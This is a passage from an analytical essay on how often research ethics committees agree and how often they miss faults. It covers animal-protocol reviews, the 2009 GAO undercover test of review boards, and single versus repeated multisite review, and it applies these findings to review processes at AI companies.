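Plous and Herzog (2001), in *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, tested how often the American committees that must approve most research on animals agree about the same study. They recruited 50 committees at random, paid each $400, and asked for the last three protocols on animal behavior that each had reviewed. They removed anything identifying the researchers or the university, then sent each of the 150 protocols to a second committee. The second committee could approve the protocol as written, approve it with conditions, defer the decision until it had more information, or reject it.

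In the public lecture *The Animal Research Controversy*, Herzog (2013) said that a second committee made a different decision from the first 79% of the time. *Consistency of judgements on animal research protocols*, a 2001 note in the journal *Animal Welfare*, reported that agreement was no better than chance whether or not the procedures were severe.

The second committees were harsher. By Herzog's account, they disapproved 17 protocols, 16 of which the first committees had approved. Some descriptions of the study make the gap sound wider. Rice (2011), in *The institutional review board is an impediment to human research*, wrote that other committees approved the protocols "only a small percentage of the time". That may be true of approval as written, but the second committees disapproved just 17 of the 150 protocols, or 11%. Most of the disagreements must have been milder, for example when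 one committee approved a protocol as written and the other wanted changes.

*Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions* (Hansen, Goodman and Chandna, 2012), which has a co-author from the animal rights group PETA, adds that the committees had approved 98% of their own protocols, or about 147 of the 150. An outsider can use this figure to estimate the likelihood ratio for a first approval, counting a protocol as bad if the second committee disapproved it. The first committees approved 94% of the protocols that the second ones disapproved (16 of 17) and 98.5% of the rest (about 131 of 133). Dividing the second percentage by the first gives a ratio of 1.05, even lower than the 1.1 for reviewers who miss 90% of unsafe releases.

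The second committees could be wrong too, and a ratio that depends on three initial refusals is shaky. But it couldn't have been much higher. If all three of those protocols had been among the 17, the ratio would still have been only 1.2, because committees that refuse three protocols can't have caught more than three bad ones. (They may have repaired others by asking for changes, which this sum ignores.)

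It is not clear why the second committees were harsher. They were reviewing strangers' work, so no colleague's project depended on their decision. The first committees may have been too lenient with their own researchers, or may have known things about the laboratory that weren't in the file. According to the *Animal Welfare* note, the second committees' harshness explains only part of the disagreement.

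Members of the same committee also disagreed. Plous and Herzog asked them to rate the protocols separately, and found poor agreement on the quality of the design, the clarity of the writing and the scientific value. Reviewers judged 61% of the protocols to be hard to understand, poorly designed or unconvincing about the type and number of animals, though a committee had already approved most of them.

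Committee members did agree on how much pain the animals would suffer. Varga (2013), in *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process*, notes that this was the only question for which they had detailed criteria. She also describes a 1989 test by Dresser, in which 32 committees judged four invented protocols. The committees mostly agreed on the need to reduce pain, but agreed less on how to assess whether using animals was justified.

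Written criteria probably help, then, but they don't guarantee agreement. Herzog asked three members of his university's committee which federal pain category they would choose for a study that involved netting wild sparrows and drawing their blood. One chose the category for no pain, one chose the category for pain that the researchers relieve, and one chose the category for unrelieved pain.

### One approval as a noisy signal

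In Britain, researchers need approval from only one ethics committee, even for a trial at many hospitals. If Gale and colleagues had applied to one of the 12 committees at random, they would have had a 75% chance of approval. If that committee had refused and they could have tried one of the other 11, their chance there would have been nine in 11, or 82%. If the rules had required two approvals from the start, the same trial would have had a 55% chance of getting both, and if they had required three, a 38% chance of getting all three.

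If the question has a right answer, the split also means that at least a quarter of the committees got it wrong. If opt-out consent was unacceptable in this trial, nine of the 12 committees (75%) missed the fault, and if it was acceptable, three (25%) wrongly refused it. This minimum comes from one question in one application, so it shouldn't be applied to other kinds of fault or to AI companies.

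No such calculation exists for the share of committees that were right. All 12 accepted the use of electronic records, but they could all have been mistaken. Herzog's lecture mentions a trial that gave premature babies different levels of oxygen. Twenty-three American ethics committees had approved its consent forms. In March 2013, federal officials wrote that they had found problems with the forms, which in Herzog's summary didn't tell parents that the trial could harm their child. Some prominent researchers disputed the finding. If the officials were right, all 23 committees had approved flawed forms, and having 23 approvals was no better than having one.

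An AI company whose five committees always agree could therefore have five good committees, five that share a blind spot, or five that approve everything. Agreement is more informative if the committees sometimes refuse releases and tend to refuse the same ones.

### What reviewers can find together

When reviewers disagree because they notice different things, the group can find more problems than any one member could, and more than a group of the same size whose members all notice the same things.

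In the herbal medicine exercise, the average committee raised about 24 of the 130 themes, and the most thorough one raised 37. All 15 committees together raised three and a half times as many as the most thorough one.

Some of the extra themes mattered. Ten of the 15 committees commented on the risk that infections would get worse or on how the researchers would detect side effects. A single committee chosen at random had a one in three chance of mentioning neither. The chance that every committee would miss both falls to about 10% with two committees and 2% with three. Less common concerns need more committees to catch them. Five committees wanted evidence that the medicines regulator had approved the herbs, and three committees chosen at random would all have failed to ask for it 26% of the time.

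These figures overstate the benefit because Trace and Kolstoe counted favorable and neutral comments along with criticisms. The researchers seeking approval had also worked hard to find a regulated supply of herbs, so a committee that didn't ask about the supply may have been satisfied with the explanation in the file.

What a company does with its reviewers' findings also matters more than how much they find. Suppose five reviewers each notice 30% of a product's serious faults, independently of one another. If the company fixes every fault that any of them reports, it will fix 83% of the faults (1 − 0.7^5). If it fixes only those that at least three of the same five report, it will fix 16%, which is less than the 30% it would fix by acting on everything one reviewer reports. As with the AI-written programs that voted on each answer, requiring a majority filters out mistakes made by only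 one reviewer, but it also discards correct warnings raised by only one.

A company can get the poor result without holding a vote. Someone may reduce the reviewers' comments to a list of common concerns before the product team sees them, or a manager may dismiss a problem that only one committee raised as that committee's pet concern. Trace and Kolstoe's score carries a similar risk if administrators use it as a target, since a committee can raise its score by leaving out concerns that the others are unlikely to mention.

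Acting on every comment isn't practical either, because comments sometimes conflict. In the sleep box exercise, some committees saw including vulnerable young mothers as a problem, while others thought it necessary to the research. A serious correction can also be easy to miss in a long list of small ones. English committees typically have 45 minutes for each study, and Trace and Kolstoe concluded that they spend much of it on less significant issues. Pooling works best when someone sorts the findings by seriousness, decides between conflicting ones, and has to give a reason for setting any aside.

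### Local conditions and moral disagreement

Defenders of the system can say that some variation is healthy. A committee may know that its hospital lacks the staff to carry out a procedure safely, or that many of its patients speak another language. Committees may also disagree about ethics in good faith, so different verdicts needn't mean that anyone made a mistake.

Local knowledge can't explain much of the variation in England. A single committee's approval there covers hospitals across the country, so the committees in each exercise were judging the same study in the same places. Local knowledge is a more plausible explanation in the United States, where a hospital's committee traditionally approved research for its own patients. But Rice cites a study by Ravina and colleagues of a Parkinson's disease trial at many hospitals, in which 76% of the changes local committees made to the consent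 form were standard institutional wording. The committees made no substantive changes to the protocol.

Other American committees asked for more than changes in wording. Rice also describes a study of cancer care by Schneider and colleagues, which three ethics committees had approved before it went to 65 institutions. Committees at 20 of these demanded changes to the protocol, and 35 wanted changes to the consent form. Six required the patient's doctor to give active consent before the researchers could contact the patient. Whether a doctor should have that say is a real ethical question, but it's hard to see why the answer should differ between hospitals.

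The best example of reasonable moral disagreement is opt-out consent in the WHEAT trial. One of the committees that refused thought it essential for parents to sign something, so that they understood what they were agreeing to. Gale and colleagues had argued that doctors don't normally ask parents before stopping or continuing feeds, and that asking parents to opt in would leave out some of the sicker babies. *Parent and practitioner experiences of opt-out consent in neonatal intensive care* (2025) reports that the ethical debate continues, and cites a review of 30 studies that found none of the consent processes in newborn trials satisfactory.

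The trial's later history doesn't settle the committees' disagreement. *The WHEAT pilot trial* describes a plan that kept opt-out consent, but *Challenges of a simplified opt-out consent process* found that staff asked parents for spoken consent in practice. They asked partly because the paperwork required them to record consent and partly out of habit. The three committees that refused had seen a difficulty that the staff also felt, though most of the health professionals thought opt-out consent was ethically acceptable.

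The English committees mostly disagreed about more mundane matters. In the herbal medicine exercise, 48 of the 130 themes were about the information sheet or the consent form, and many of the others were also administrative. In the sleep box exercise, 12 of the 20 committees commented on typing errors, grammar, formatting or titles in the information sheet, and 11 commented on where parents should put the box while the baby was in it.

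Some disagreements were over questions whose correct answer didn't depend on local conditions or moral judgment. For instance, the herbal medicine committees differed over whether the researchers would be storing human tissue as British law defines it, a question a lawyer could have settled for all 15.

Disagreements between animal research committees are the hardest to explain by differences in moral views. If they came from different views about animal suffering, the committees should have agreed more often about mild procedures than about severe ones, but they did no better than chance on either. Individual members agreed about the pain involved but disagreed about whether a protocol was well designed and whether it was clearly written, which people with very different ethical views should be able to agree on.

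## How often reviewers miss serious faults

According to the National Academies, 96% to 99% of the committee members and researchers whom Gray and colleagues surveyed in the mid-1970s agreed that ethics review had protected the people in studies, at least to some extent. They may well have been right, but they couldn't know how many faults review had missed. Members could remember the faults they caught, but they would learn of a missed one only if it later hurt someone. Agreement between committees doesn't show how many faults they missed either.

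In a planted-fault test, the testers write a case with serious faults in it, submit it to reviewers and count how many approve it. Because the testers put the faults there, they know that any approval is a mistake.

### Three flawed protocols

In a study published in 1982, Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz sent the same three research protocols to the ethics committees of 32 major universities with medical colleges, and 22 committees reviewed them and recorded their judgments. Each protocol raised serious ethical issues, had flaws in its scientific design and came with an incomplete consent form.

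The committees' judgments varied, and the National Academies reports that "a substantial number approved the flawed designs". It gives no count for any of the three protocols, so readers can't calculate a miss rate from its summary. It is also unclear whether the committees that approved a flawed design approved the whole protocol. The committees objected fairly consistently to the consent forms, though they differed on the specific deficiencies, so some may have accepted a flawed design but refused to approve the protocol as it stood. In an ordinary review, the researchers could then have fixed the consent form and kept the bad design.

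The chair of one participating committee rejected Goldman and Katz's conclusion that committees needed more regulation to make them consistent. The chair also disagreed that judging scientific design was part of a committee's job. Goldman and Katz replied with criticisms of their own.

American federal rules now require committees to weigh a study's risks against the importance of the knowledge it might produce, and a study that can't answer its own question produces very little. Chlebowski's hospital committee deferred protocols for this reason. A committee probably can't weigh the two without judging the design, so approving a bad design seems to count as missing a fault, though it wouldn't if the chair was right about design.

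The dispute also matters to anyone reading a list of corporate committees. If each committee thinks a certain kind of fault is another committee's job, they will all miss it, however careful they are with the rest.

### What committees spend their attention on

*Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes a study by Lidz and colleagues of 104 reviews by 20 committee panels at ten large medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent document in 88% of the reviews, and they often asked for changes to the research design too. For studies with more than minimal risk, 21% of the reviews didn't address ways to reduce the risk, and half didn't compare the risks with the benefits.

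A panel might not discuss a risk because its members had read the precautions beforehand and found nothing to add. But if half of the panels' reviews of riskier studies include no comparison of risks and benefits, a study with a well-written consent form and a dangerous procedure has a fair chance of being approved.

### The undercover test of 2009

Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, submitted a study of roughly that kind. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), testimony to Congress by the head of the investigating unit, describes the operation, which tested three parts of the system from January 2008 to March 2009.

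The investigators invented an ethics board with made-up officials and a mailbox for an address. They registered it with the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), built it a website and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent them a protocol and asked the board to approve one of its clinics as a new site for trials involving invasive surgery. Five more companies inquired. The investigators had no medical expertise, but they could have approved the site without any federal agency having to know, because the research was privately funded and didn't involve a regulated product. They turned the company down and destroyed its documents.

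The investigators also invented a medical device company and applied to HHS for an assurance, which is an organization's declaration that it will follow the federal rules for research on people. Researchers need one before they can receive federal money for such work. The investigators named their own fake board as the reviewer, and HHS approved the application based on an online form and a faxed signature. The law required HHS to consider whether the board was adequate, but the director of the office responsible said he would need more staff to do that. Three employees handled about 300 registrations and 300 assurance applications a month, or roughly ten per person per working day.

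Then the investigators wrote a protocol for a device that didn't exist, a gel to help women heal after surgery. The gel matched several of the government's published examples of significant-risk devices. The protocol was vague in places and mentioned animal tests without giving the results. The investigators sent it, with a forged résumé and medical license for the lead researcher, to three commercial ethics boards they had picked because the boards required little initial paperwork. They dealt with all three by e-mail or fax.

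One board, which American Medical News (2009) identified as Coast Independent Review Board of Colorado Springs, approved the study. Coast asked for minor edits, including a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could understand. The investigators rewrote the form with medical information from the internet, and all seven board members voted to approve the study. The minutes described the gel as "probably very safe" and recorded that no risk assessment was necessary. Coast had accepted the investigators' false claim that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already cleared the gel for sale. A quick search of the agency's public database would have found no such clearance.

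The other two boards, which Kutz called IRB 2 and IRB 3, rejected the protocol. IRB 2 asked for the animal results, and its manager later said she had worried about infection and even sepsis. IRB 3 asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would record the incisions. Its members voted unanimously against the study, and one called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". Both boards raised so many questions that the investigators gave up, because they lacked the expertise to invent answers.

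Coast's website promised a "triple check" for quality. The whole board had accepted the same false statement, and outsiders could learn nothing about the gel from the seven votes or the triple check, even though both sound like a lot of review.

One unchecked approval also made the next one easier to get. The investigators posted their assurance number on the fake company's website, and representatives of one of the rejecting boards said the number had made the company more credible. HHS officials told the GAO that they didn't consider the assurance process a meaningful protection. They expected anyone who lied to be exposed later, when applying for federal money, but a company with private money would never apply.

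### Forged papers and visible faults

None of the three boards questioned the forged résumé or license. Defenders of the system thought it unreasonable to expect them to. In Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*, Felix Khin-Maung-Gyi, who ran another commercial board that was then taking over some of Coast's studies, said that exposing such an elaborate scheme would have been "a stretch of the imagination". He was reassured that two of the boards had rejected the protocol, and he blamed "one bad apple".

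Marjorie Speers, who headed an organization that accredits ethics boards, was less reassured and said that some hospital boards could have made the same mistake as Coast. Her organization also had an interest, since it wants boards to seek accreditation and none of the three had it. But she based her view on hundreds of applications, and she pointed to faults that a board could have caught without suspecting fraud. The protocol was short for a study that would implant a risky device, and it had no plan for monitoring safety during the trial. According to Speers, many boards are unsure what such a plan should contain.

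The test therefore measured how boards handle two kinds of fault. A careful reader could see that the file contained no good evidence of safety, but one of the three boards accepted it anyway. Detecting the forgery required checking the papers against an outside source, and all three boards missed it. An accounting firm that receives a false record of expenses is in a similar position, except that the boards could have made some calls to check what they were given.

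Checking who will run a study can matter even when nobody has forged anything. Kutz described a Texas trial of an antipsychotic drug in which a 47-year-old man died in 2002 after 22 days of fever, severe diarrhea, a rapid heartbeat and kidney failure. The lead researcher had repeatedly handed control of the trial to a man with no US medical license. The drug's warning label listed some of the symptoms, but the ethics board hadn't made sure that participants knew about them from the start.

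The comparison between Coast and the other two boards may not be quite fair. Kutz mentions the false claim of FDA clearance only in connection with Coast. If the investigators didn't make that claim to IRB 2 and IRB 3, those boards had an easier test, without that reassurance. They also rejected only a first submission. A better-prepared fraudster might have won their approval by sending convincing animal data.

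Coast called the operation illegal and unnecessary, but the FDA found that Coast had broken several rules and hadn't carried out the robust review required for approval. Coast stopped accepting new studies and promised a new chair, new members and new procedures. Soon afterward, it announced that it would close.

### What one approval out of three can show

Three boards are a tiny sample. The table shows how often exactly one of three boards would approve a study like this at different miss rates, assuming the boards are equally good and independent. The last column applies each miss rate to the invented company from earlier, where 10% of releases are unsafe before review and reviewers approve every safe one.

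| Miss rate for faults this obvious | Chance that exactly one of three boards approves | Chance that an approved release is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 38% | 2.2% |
| 33% | 44% | 3.6% |
| 60% | 29% | 6.3% |
| 90% | 3% | 9.1% |

The result is compatible with a miss rate anywhere from about 5% to well over 60%. It is evidence against a rate of 90%, at which two rejections out of three would be rare. So these boards were probably better than the weak reviewers in the earlier example at catching glaring faults that a reader can see in the file. The investigators chose boards with light paperwork, so more demanding boards may do better still.

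The estimated miss rate has to be much higher for the forged credentials. Even if each review had a 50% chance of missing them, three reviews in a row would all miss them only one time in eight. The safest assumption is that an approval is almost no evidence that a fault of this kind is absent.

The people who rejected the gel also described it as an unusually bad proposal. A reviewer who catches the riskiest study of their career may still miss a dangerous one that is less extreme. The investigators didn't check whether the gel would have been as hazardous as the two boards feared, but the lack of safety evidence was reason enough to refuse it.

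Neither Goldman and Katz nor the GAO submitted a sound protocol alongside the bad ones, so a board that rejected everything would have passed both tests. IRB 2 and IRB 3 gave detailed reasons, which suggests they could tell sound protocols from bad ones, but nobody measured how many good studies they reject. If they reject many, the figures in the table's last column are too low.

### Approved studies on a second reading

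Planted faults are artificial, so it also helps to examine studies that reviewers approved in practice. In 1994, President Clinton set up the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) to investigate experiments from the Cold War. It also looked at 125 more recent protocols, 84 of them involving radiation, that five federal agencies had approved and funded between 1990 and 1993.

Two people, at least one of them a member of ACHRE, read the documents for each protocol and rated their ethical concerns from 1 (none) to 5 (serious). According to the National Academies' summary of the committee's 1996 final report, 34% of the protocols got a 1, 34% got a 2, 18% got a 3, and 14% (17 or 18 protocols) got a 4 or 5. All the protocols rated 4 or 5 involved more than minimal risk.

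Many of the concerns were about consent, the subject on which ethics committees ask for the most changes. Some consent forms suggested that patients might benefit from an experimental drug when this was highly unlikely. The readers also worried about whether people were free to refuse, and about including people with a limited ability to decide for themselves.

ACHRE acknowledged that it had judged only the documents available to it, and more information might have removed some of its concerns. A doctor may explain a study better than the form does. ACHRE also interviewed patients at cancer and heart clinics, and most of those who had taken part in research, or had been asked to, felt free to decline or leave. But a study with good documents can still be conducted poorly, so ACHRE could have either overestimated or underestimated the problems.

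The 14% is the share of approved studies that still had a serious problem, not a miss rate. That share is closer to what a customer or regulator wants to know about a product. It is higher than the 10% that the invented company starts with before any review.

An outsider can't turn the 14% into a miss rate without knowing how many proposals had serious problems when they arrived. Suppose ACHRE's readers were right, and the original reviewers repaired some proposals but refused none. If 20% of the proposals arrived with a serious problem, the reviewers missed 70% of those (14 out of 20). If half did, they missed 28%, and if all did, they still missed 14%. These figures would all be lower if the reviewers had also refused some proposals, though committees seem to refuse few studies.

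Two-thirds of the sample involved radiation, and the protocols are now more than thirty years old. Ethics committees may have improved since then, but nobody seems to measure routinely whether they have. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) still lists examining their effectiveness among the actions needed.

### What carries over to AI companies

Reviewers plausibly miss 20% to 60% of the serious faults they could see in the file, and close to 100% of those they could find only by checking what the applicant told them. The first range is a judgment from thin evidence. None of these studies tested an AI company's reviewers, so an outsider can't assume that either figure applies to them.

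A company's reviewers often have test results. They also know who built the product, so they are unlikely to be fooled by an invented colleague with a forged license. But familiarity can make people check less. Speers said that hospital boards generally don't verify the credentials of their own institution's employees, because they assume that the staff are qualified. In her experience, the accredited commercial boards were often more rigorous because they didn't know the researchers.

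The faults differ as well. An ethics board can notice that a protocol has no safety monitoring plan by reading the whole protocol, but careful reading won't reveal a fault in an AI product if the company's tests never covered that fault.

Coast skipped the risk assessment because the applicant said that another body had already cleared the device, and reviewers inside a company could easily make the same mistake. Google's process allows reviewers of an AI application to rely on an earlier approval of the underlying model, and Microsoft's software sets a product's requirements partly from the product team's own answers. Relying on earlier work saves time and is often reasonable, but the earlier approval may have covered a different version or use without anyone checking.

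## What repeated ethics review of one study adds

If relying on an earlier approval is risky, the alternative is to review everything again, as American hospitals did for decades. When the government first set up protections for research participants, most clinical studies were run at a single institution, according to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, as cited in Medtech Insight's *NIH Proposes Using Single IRB to Streamline Research*. Each institution had its own board review its studies, and continued to do so after trials had spread to dozens of hospitals.

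By 2013, federal agencies supported letting one central board review a whole trial, but some hospitals wouldn't give up their own review. In *Using Central IRBs for Multicenter Clinical Trials in the United States*, Flynn, Hahn and colleagues (2013) attributed part of this reluctance to how hospitals organized their reviews. Many ran other checks, such as those for financial conflicts of interest, through the ethics board's office. Staff saw these checks as part of ethical review, so they didn't know who would do them if an outside board took over.

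### Approvals that repeated an earlier one

Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed one low-risk project through 14 American hospitals. Nurses carried a pocket card for ten shifts and noted breakdowns in the ward's routine that they had to work around. The project involved no contact with patients.

The board of the University of Texas Health Science Center at San Antonio, which coordinated the project, approved it first. The coordinators then sent each hospital the approved protocol and a template application with the answers filled in. They also invited each hospital's board to hand oversight to San Antonio, but only one did, and the other 13 reviewed the project themselves. Twelve of the 14 hospitals, including the one that relied on San Antonio, used expedited review, in which one or a few experienced members decide for the board.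 The other two took the project to a full board meeting. All 14 approved it without revising the protocol or the consent form.

Researchers in Germany had a similar experience with riskier studies. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* (Kästner, Behre and colleagues, 2015) describes two studies. A plan to test children with abdominal or limb pain for a rare inherited disease went to 19 ethics committees, and a trial in stroke patients of a device that pulls clots out of blood vessels went to 16. One of the 35 submissions went to a committee in Austria and the rest went to German ones.

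No committee objected to either study, but the stroke trial went on hold "for scientific reasons" before the last committee had decided. Kästner and colleagues don't give the reasons. Fifteen committees may have overlooked a weakness, or new results may have emerged that none of them could have known about.

The longest list of approvals comes from an Irish study of aging among people with an intellectual disability, described in *IRB challenges in multisite studies* (McCausland, Haigh and colleagues, 2024). The study recruits participants through the organizations that support them. For the fourth round of data collection, in 2019, the researchers needed approval from 48 local bodies as well as the host university, Trinity College Dublin. Forty-three of the local bodies accepted Trinity's approval along with a letter summarizing what had changed since the previous round, and the other five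 wanted a new application.

The three papers cover 96 local approvals: 14 in the United States, 34 in Germany and Austria, and 48 in Ireland. In exactly half of them, the approving body accepted someone else's decision without a full review of its own. The Irish researchers could truthfully say that 48 bodies had approved the fourth round, or 49 with Trinity, but only six had received a full application for it. (Most of the others had approved the study's first round about a decade earlier.)

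None of the 96 decisions was a refusal, but the studies may have had no serious faults. The people who ran the studies also wrote the papers, and researchers waiting for permission to start are likely to notice the delay from a review more than its benefits.

### What the extra reviews changed

Committees asked for 65 changes to the consent documents of the two German studies. The table regroups Kästner and colleagues' categories by how closely they relate to participants' safety.

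| What the change was about | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Readability, grammar and layout | 25 | 38% |
| Content of the information | 15 | 23% |
| Data protection, sample storage and how staff obtain consent | 23 | 35% |
| Risks of the test or treatment | 2 | 3% |

Changes to data protection can matter a lot to a family whose child is having a genetic test, and some of the changes to content may also have helped people decide whether to take part. But only two changes concerned physical risk, and they altered the documents' description of the risk, not the test or treatment itself. Four committees also suggested changes to the protocols, but these were clarifications of wording or general scientific discussion, and the researchers didn't amend either protocol.

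The first committee to see each study asked for the most changes, with 19 for the children's study and 15 for the stroke trial. No later committee asked for more than ten. This could be because the first committee found most of the problems and the researchers fixed them, or because later committees trusted the first one and read less carefully.

Committees intervene more in some trials. In an asthma trial at 44 American centers, 91% of review boards wanted changes to the consent form and 43% wanted changes to the protocol, according to a study by Stair and colleagues that Kästner and colleagues cite. Those percentages don't show whether the changes made patients safer.

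The clearest gain for participants came in the nurses' study. Review boards worried that nurses might find it hard to refuse if their own supervisors asked for consent. The coordinators, local researchers and boards agreed that supervisors would take no part in asking, and would leave the room if the request came up at a staff meeting. Patel and colleagues don't say which board raised the issue first, so it may have been San Antonio's. They also report no revisions to the protocol or consent form, so a count of formal revisions would have missed this gain.

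Other requests in that study had less obvious value. Two boards asked about database security and approved the project after the coordinators sent them the standard procedures. San Antonio had accepted spoken consent, but 12 of the hospitals required a signed form (the paper's abstract gives 11). A signature may make a nurse think harder before agreeing, but it also creates a record of who took part in a study whose reports were otherwise anonymous.

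In Ireland, 47 of the 48 bodies asked for no changes to the documents, and none asked for a change to the protocol. The remaining body wanted its own versions of the information leaflets and consent forms. It took 47 weeks to approve the study and accounted for 70 of the 326 calls and emails that the researchers needed to get all 48 approvals.

### The delays

The Irish study's first round of approvals took 18 months. In the fourth round, most bodies answered within 13 weeks, but six took 21 to 47 weeks. Data collection at those six started one to eight months late according to the paper's results, or up to 11 months late according to its abstract. One organization was so slow that its existing participants could join only part of that round, and it recruited no new ones.

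The length of a delay is weak evidence of how closely anyone looked. One Irish body took 44 weeks to accept Trinity's approval and the accompanying letter, but it probably wasn't reading them for all of that time. Another body required a full application and approved it within a week.

The boards weren't responsible for all of the waiting either. In the nurses' study, hospitals took an average of 45 working days to submit the application and another 30 to start after approval. The boards' decisions took 14 days, about a sixth of the total. Some of the time before submission was spent on paperwork that a single review would have made unnecessary, but two hospitals were late because of other priorities, such as accreditation visits.

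### How many reviews protect one patient

A local approval usually covers only the research at that site. A patient in a trial at 14 hospitals is therefore protected from a dangerous protocol only by her own hospital's board and, if there was one, the lead board that reviewed the trial first. If they approve, she can be enrolled even if the boards at the other 13 hospitals refuse.

Suppose each board misses 20% of unsafe trials. A review by her own hospital after the lead board's would lower the share of unsafe trials that reaches her from 20% to 4% if the boards' mistakes were independent, or to 12% at the nuclear handbook's high level of dependence. High dependence seems more realistic when the second board receives a template with the approved answers already filled in. The other 13 reviews don't lower the share further unless her hospital or the researchers act on what those boards find.

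Researchers don't always pass such findings on. In the nurses' study, the coordinators had a rule that any change a local board required to the protocol or consent form would apply only at that hospital. If one board had found a serious fault in the protocol, the fault would have remained at the other 13 hospitals. The agreement about supervisors, however, went into the instructions for every site, so the objection behind it was worth much more than one that protected the nurses at a single hospital.

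### The American move to a single board

NIH announced in 2016 that most of the multi-site studies it funds would have to use a single review board, and the policy took effect in January 2018. *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* (Green, Goodman and colleagues, 2023) explains that the aim was to remove duplicate reviews without weakening protection. A 2017 revision of the Common Rule, the policy on human research that many federal departments share, added a similar requirement (Federal Register, 2017), but institutions did not have to comply with it until about two years after the NIH policy took effect.

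Neither requirement covers a privately funded trial of a new drug, so each hospital taking part can still review the trial separately. In September 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a rule, *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research*, that would require American institutions taking part in the same FDA-regulated study to rely on one board, with some exceptions.

The proposal had not become a binding rule by June 2026, when HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan to speed up early clinical research, described the FDA as "considering rulemaking" on a single board. That month, BioCentury's *Tracking FDA’s TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) noted that formal rulemaking can take more than a year. In July, the law firm Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026) still called the proposal a potential rulemaking. In August, the Reagan-Udall Foundation's summary *The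 Foundation’s Role in Advancing Medical Product Development in the United States* (2026) listed a "Single IRB Rule" under final actions, but gave no date or details showing that the FDA had issued one.

### Whether protection fell

Operation TrialBlazer claims that separate reviews of an identical document create a burden "without any corresponding benefit to research participants". That may be right for many studies, but the plan argues for a single board by citing delay and duplication, and it offers no data on harm.

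Ferguson and Master (2016) are more cautious in *Multisite Research Ethics Review*, which reviews research from several countries. They conclude that repeated reviews may require unnecessary changes without protecting participants further. They describe delay and, in some cases, heavy use of resources as the demonstrated effects.

Green and colleagues report on a workshop in March 2022, four years after the NIH policy began. It brought together 63 people from 47 organizations, along with staff of a national program that helps institutions rely on each other's boards. They discussed workload, confusion over the rules and poor communication. The report doesn't compare harm to study participants before and after the policy.

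The workshop found that the number of reviews had fallen less than the policy suggests. Most institutions that rely on an outside board still require researchers to submit the study internally. Some then do a short administrative check, while others do something close to a full ethics review. Trials from before and after 2018 would therefore not give a clean comparison of many reviews with one.

Harm is hard to measure. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Institutional Review Board Assessment*, points out that researchers can't easily find a comparison group of people who took part in unreviewed studies. Much of the harm also depends on how staff run a study from day to day, which a board doesn't control. Review times are much easier to collect, and the main American accreditation body requires accredited organizations to report such figures.

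Comparing one review with many should be easier than comparing one with none, because some trials have one review and others have many. But if avoidable serious harm occurred in 1% of trials with many local reviews and 2% of trials with a single review, researchers would need about 2,300 trials of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to account for other differences between the trials, since a privately funded drug trial may be riskier than a federally funded study of nursing.

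The time saved by dropping repeat reviews is better documented than the effect on safety. The multi-site studies suggest that little is lost when a project is well prepared and low-risk, but they can't show the same for a dangerous trial that the first board has misjudged.

### The case for local review

A central board may not know enough about the hospitals where a trial will run. Flynn and colleagues interviewed 25 people at six research institutions that didn't routinely use central boards. The interviewees worried that an outside board wouldn't know their investigators, resources or patients, whom one described as "our friends and family".

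HHS answered part of this argument in 2011. It accepted that some studies need local knowledge, but said a hospital could supply this without repeating the whole review. Judging a study's scientific validity, its risks and benefits, or its consent form generally doesn't require a local board. Some people whom Flynn and colleagues consulted, including a patient advocate on their own team, went further and thought few, if any, local differences could justify treating patients in the same trial differently.

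The answer depends on hospitals passing on what they know, and Green and colleagues found that this often goes wrong. Central boards may not ask for the right information, and hospitals may not volunteer it. A board could then approve research that breaks a state's law, or treat a procedure as standard care when it isn't at one of the hospitals. Local knowledge matters especially in trials that compare existing treatments, such as the WHEAT trial of milk feeds, because the extra risk of joining depends on what the patient's hospital would otherwise have done.

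Under the revised Common Rule, a hospital also remains responsible for the rights and welfare of participants at its site, even when an outside board has reviewed the study. It may reasonably want to review the study itself before accepting that responsibility. It may also have a financial motive, since Flynn and colleagues list the loss of review fees from commercial sponsors among the barriers to central review.

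A further argument is that local boards can catch a central board's mistake. Suppose 14 hospitals are considering an unsafe trial, and each board misses 20% of such trials. If each hospital relies only on its own board, the trial will run at an average of 2.8 hospitals. If they all rely on one equally good central board, there is a 20% chance that the trial will run at all 14 and an 80% chance that it will run at none. The average is the same, but the trial is much more likely to run at every hospital. With 14 independent boards, at least one would almost certainly object, though this would warn the other hospitals only if they heard about it.

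The review board Coast approved the invented surgical gel in the undercover test. If a real company had chosen Coast as the only board for a trial at many hospitals, all of those hospitals would have been relying on its mistake.

That example also explains the concern about commercial boards. DIA Global Forum's *The FDA sIRB Power Shift and Its Impact on Clinical Research Efficiency* notes that under the FDA's proposal, trial sponsors would have the final say over which board reviews a study. Rosenfeld writes that commercial boards have competed for such clients by being responsive and making submission easy. This competition improved administration across the field, but a sponsor looking for speed could end up with the least demanding board. Marjorie Speers's experience suggests, though, that hospital boards aren't necessarily stricter.

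Flynn and colleagues favored central review, and one of them, Felix Khin-Maung-Gyi, headed a commercial board and had defended the system after the undercover test. But they suggested a fair way to settle doubts about quality by sending the same protocol to the outside board and the local one and comparing the results.

### Second reviews that looked at something new

The second reviews that most plausibly added protection asked a question the first board hadn't asked, or used information it didn't have. When an American hospital joins a trial that an outside board has approved, the hospital still has to check whether its investigators are competent and whether it has the nurses, pharmacy and imaging equipment to run the trial safely. Separate committees may check radiation safety, biological hazards and conflicts of interest. The central board can't answer these questions by rereading the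 protocol.

The Irish study had a review of this kind as well. Some of the people the researchers wanted to include couldn't give informed consent, and new privacy rules required the researchers to ask a national committee whether the public interest justified including them anyway. The national committee's decision concerned these people's rights and answered a different legal question from the one Trinity's committee had answered. It probably did more for participants than most of the 43 approvals that relied on Trinity's approval.

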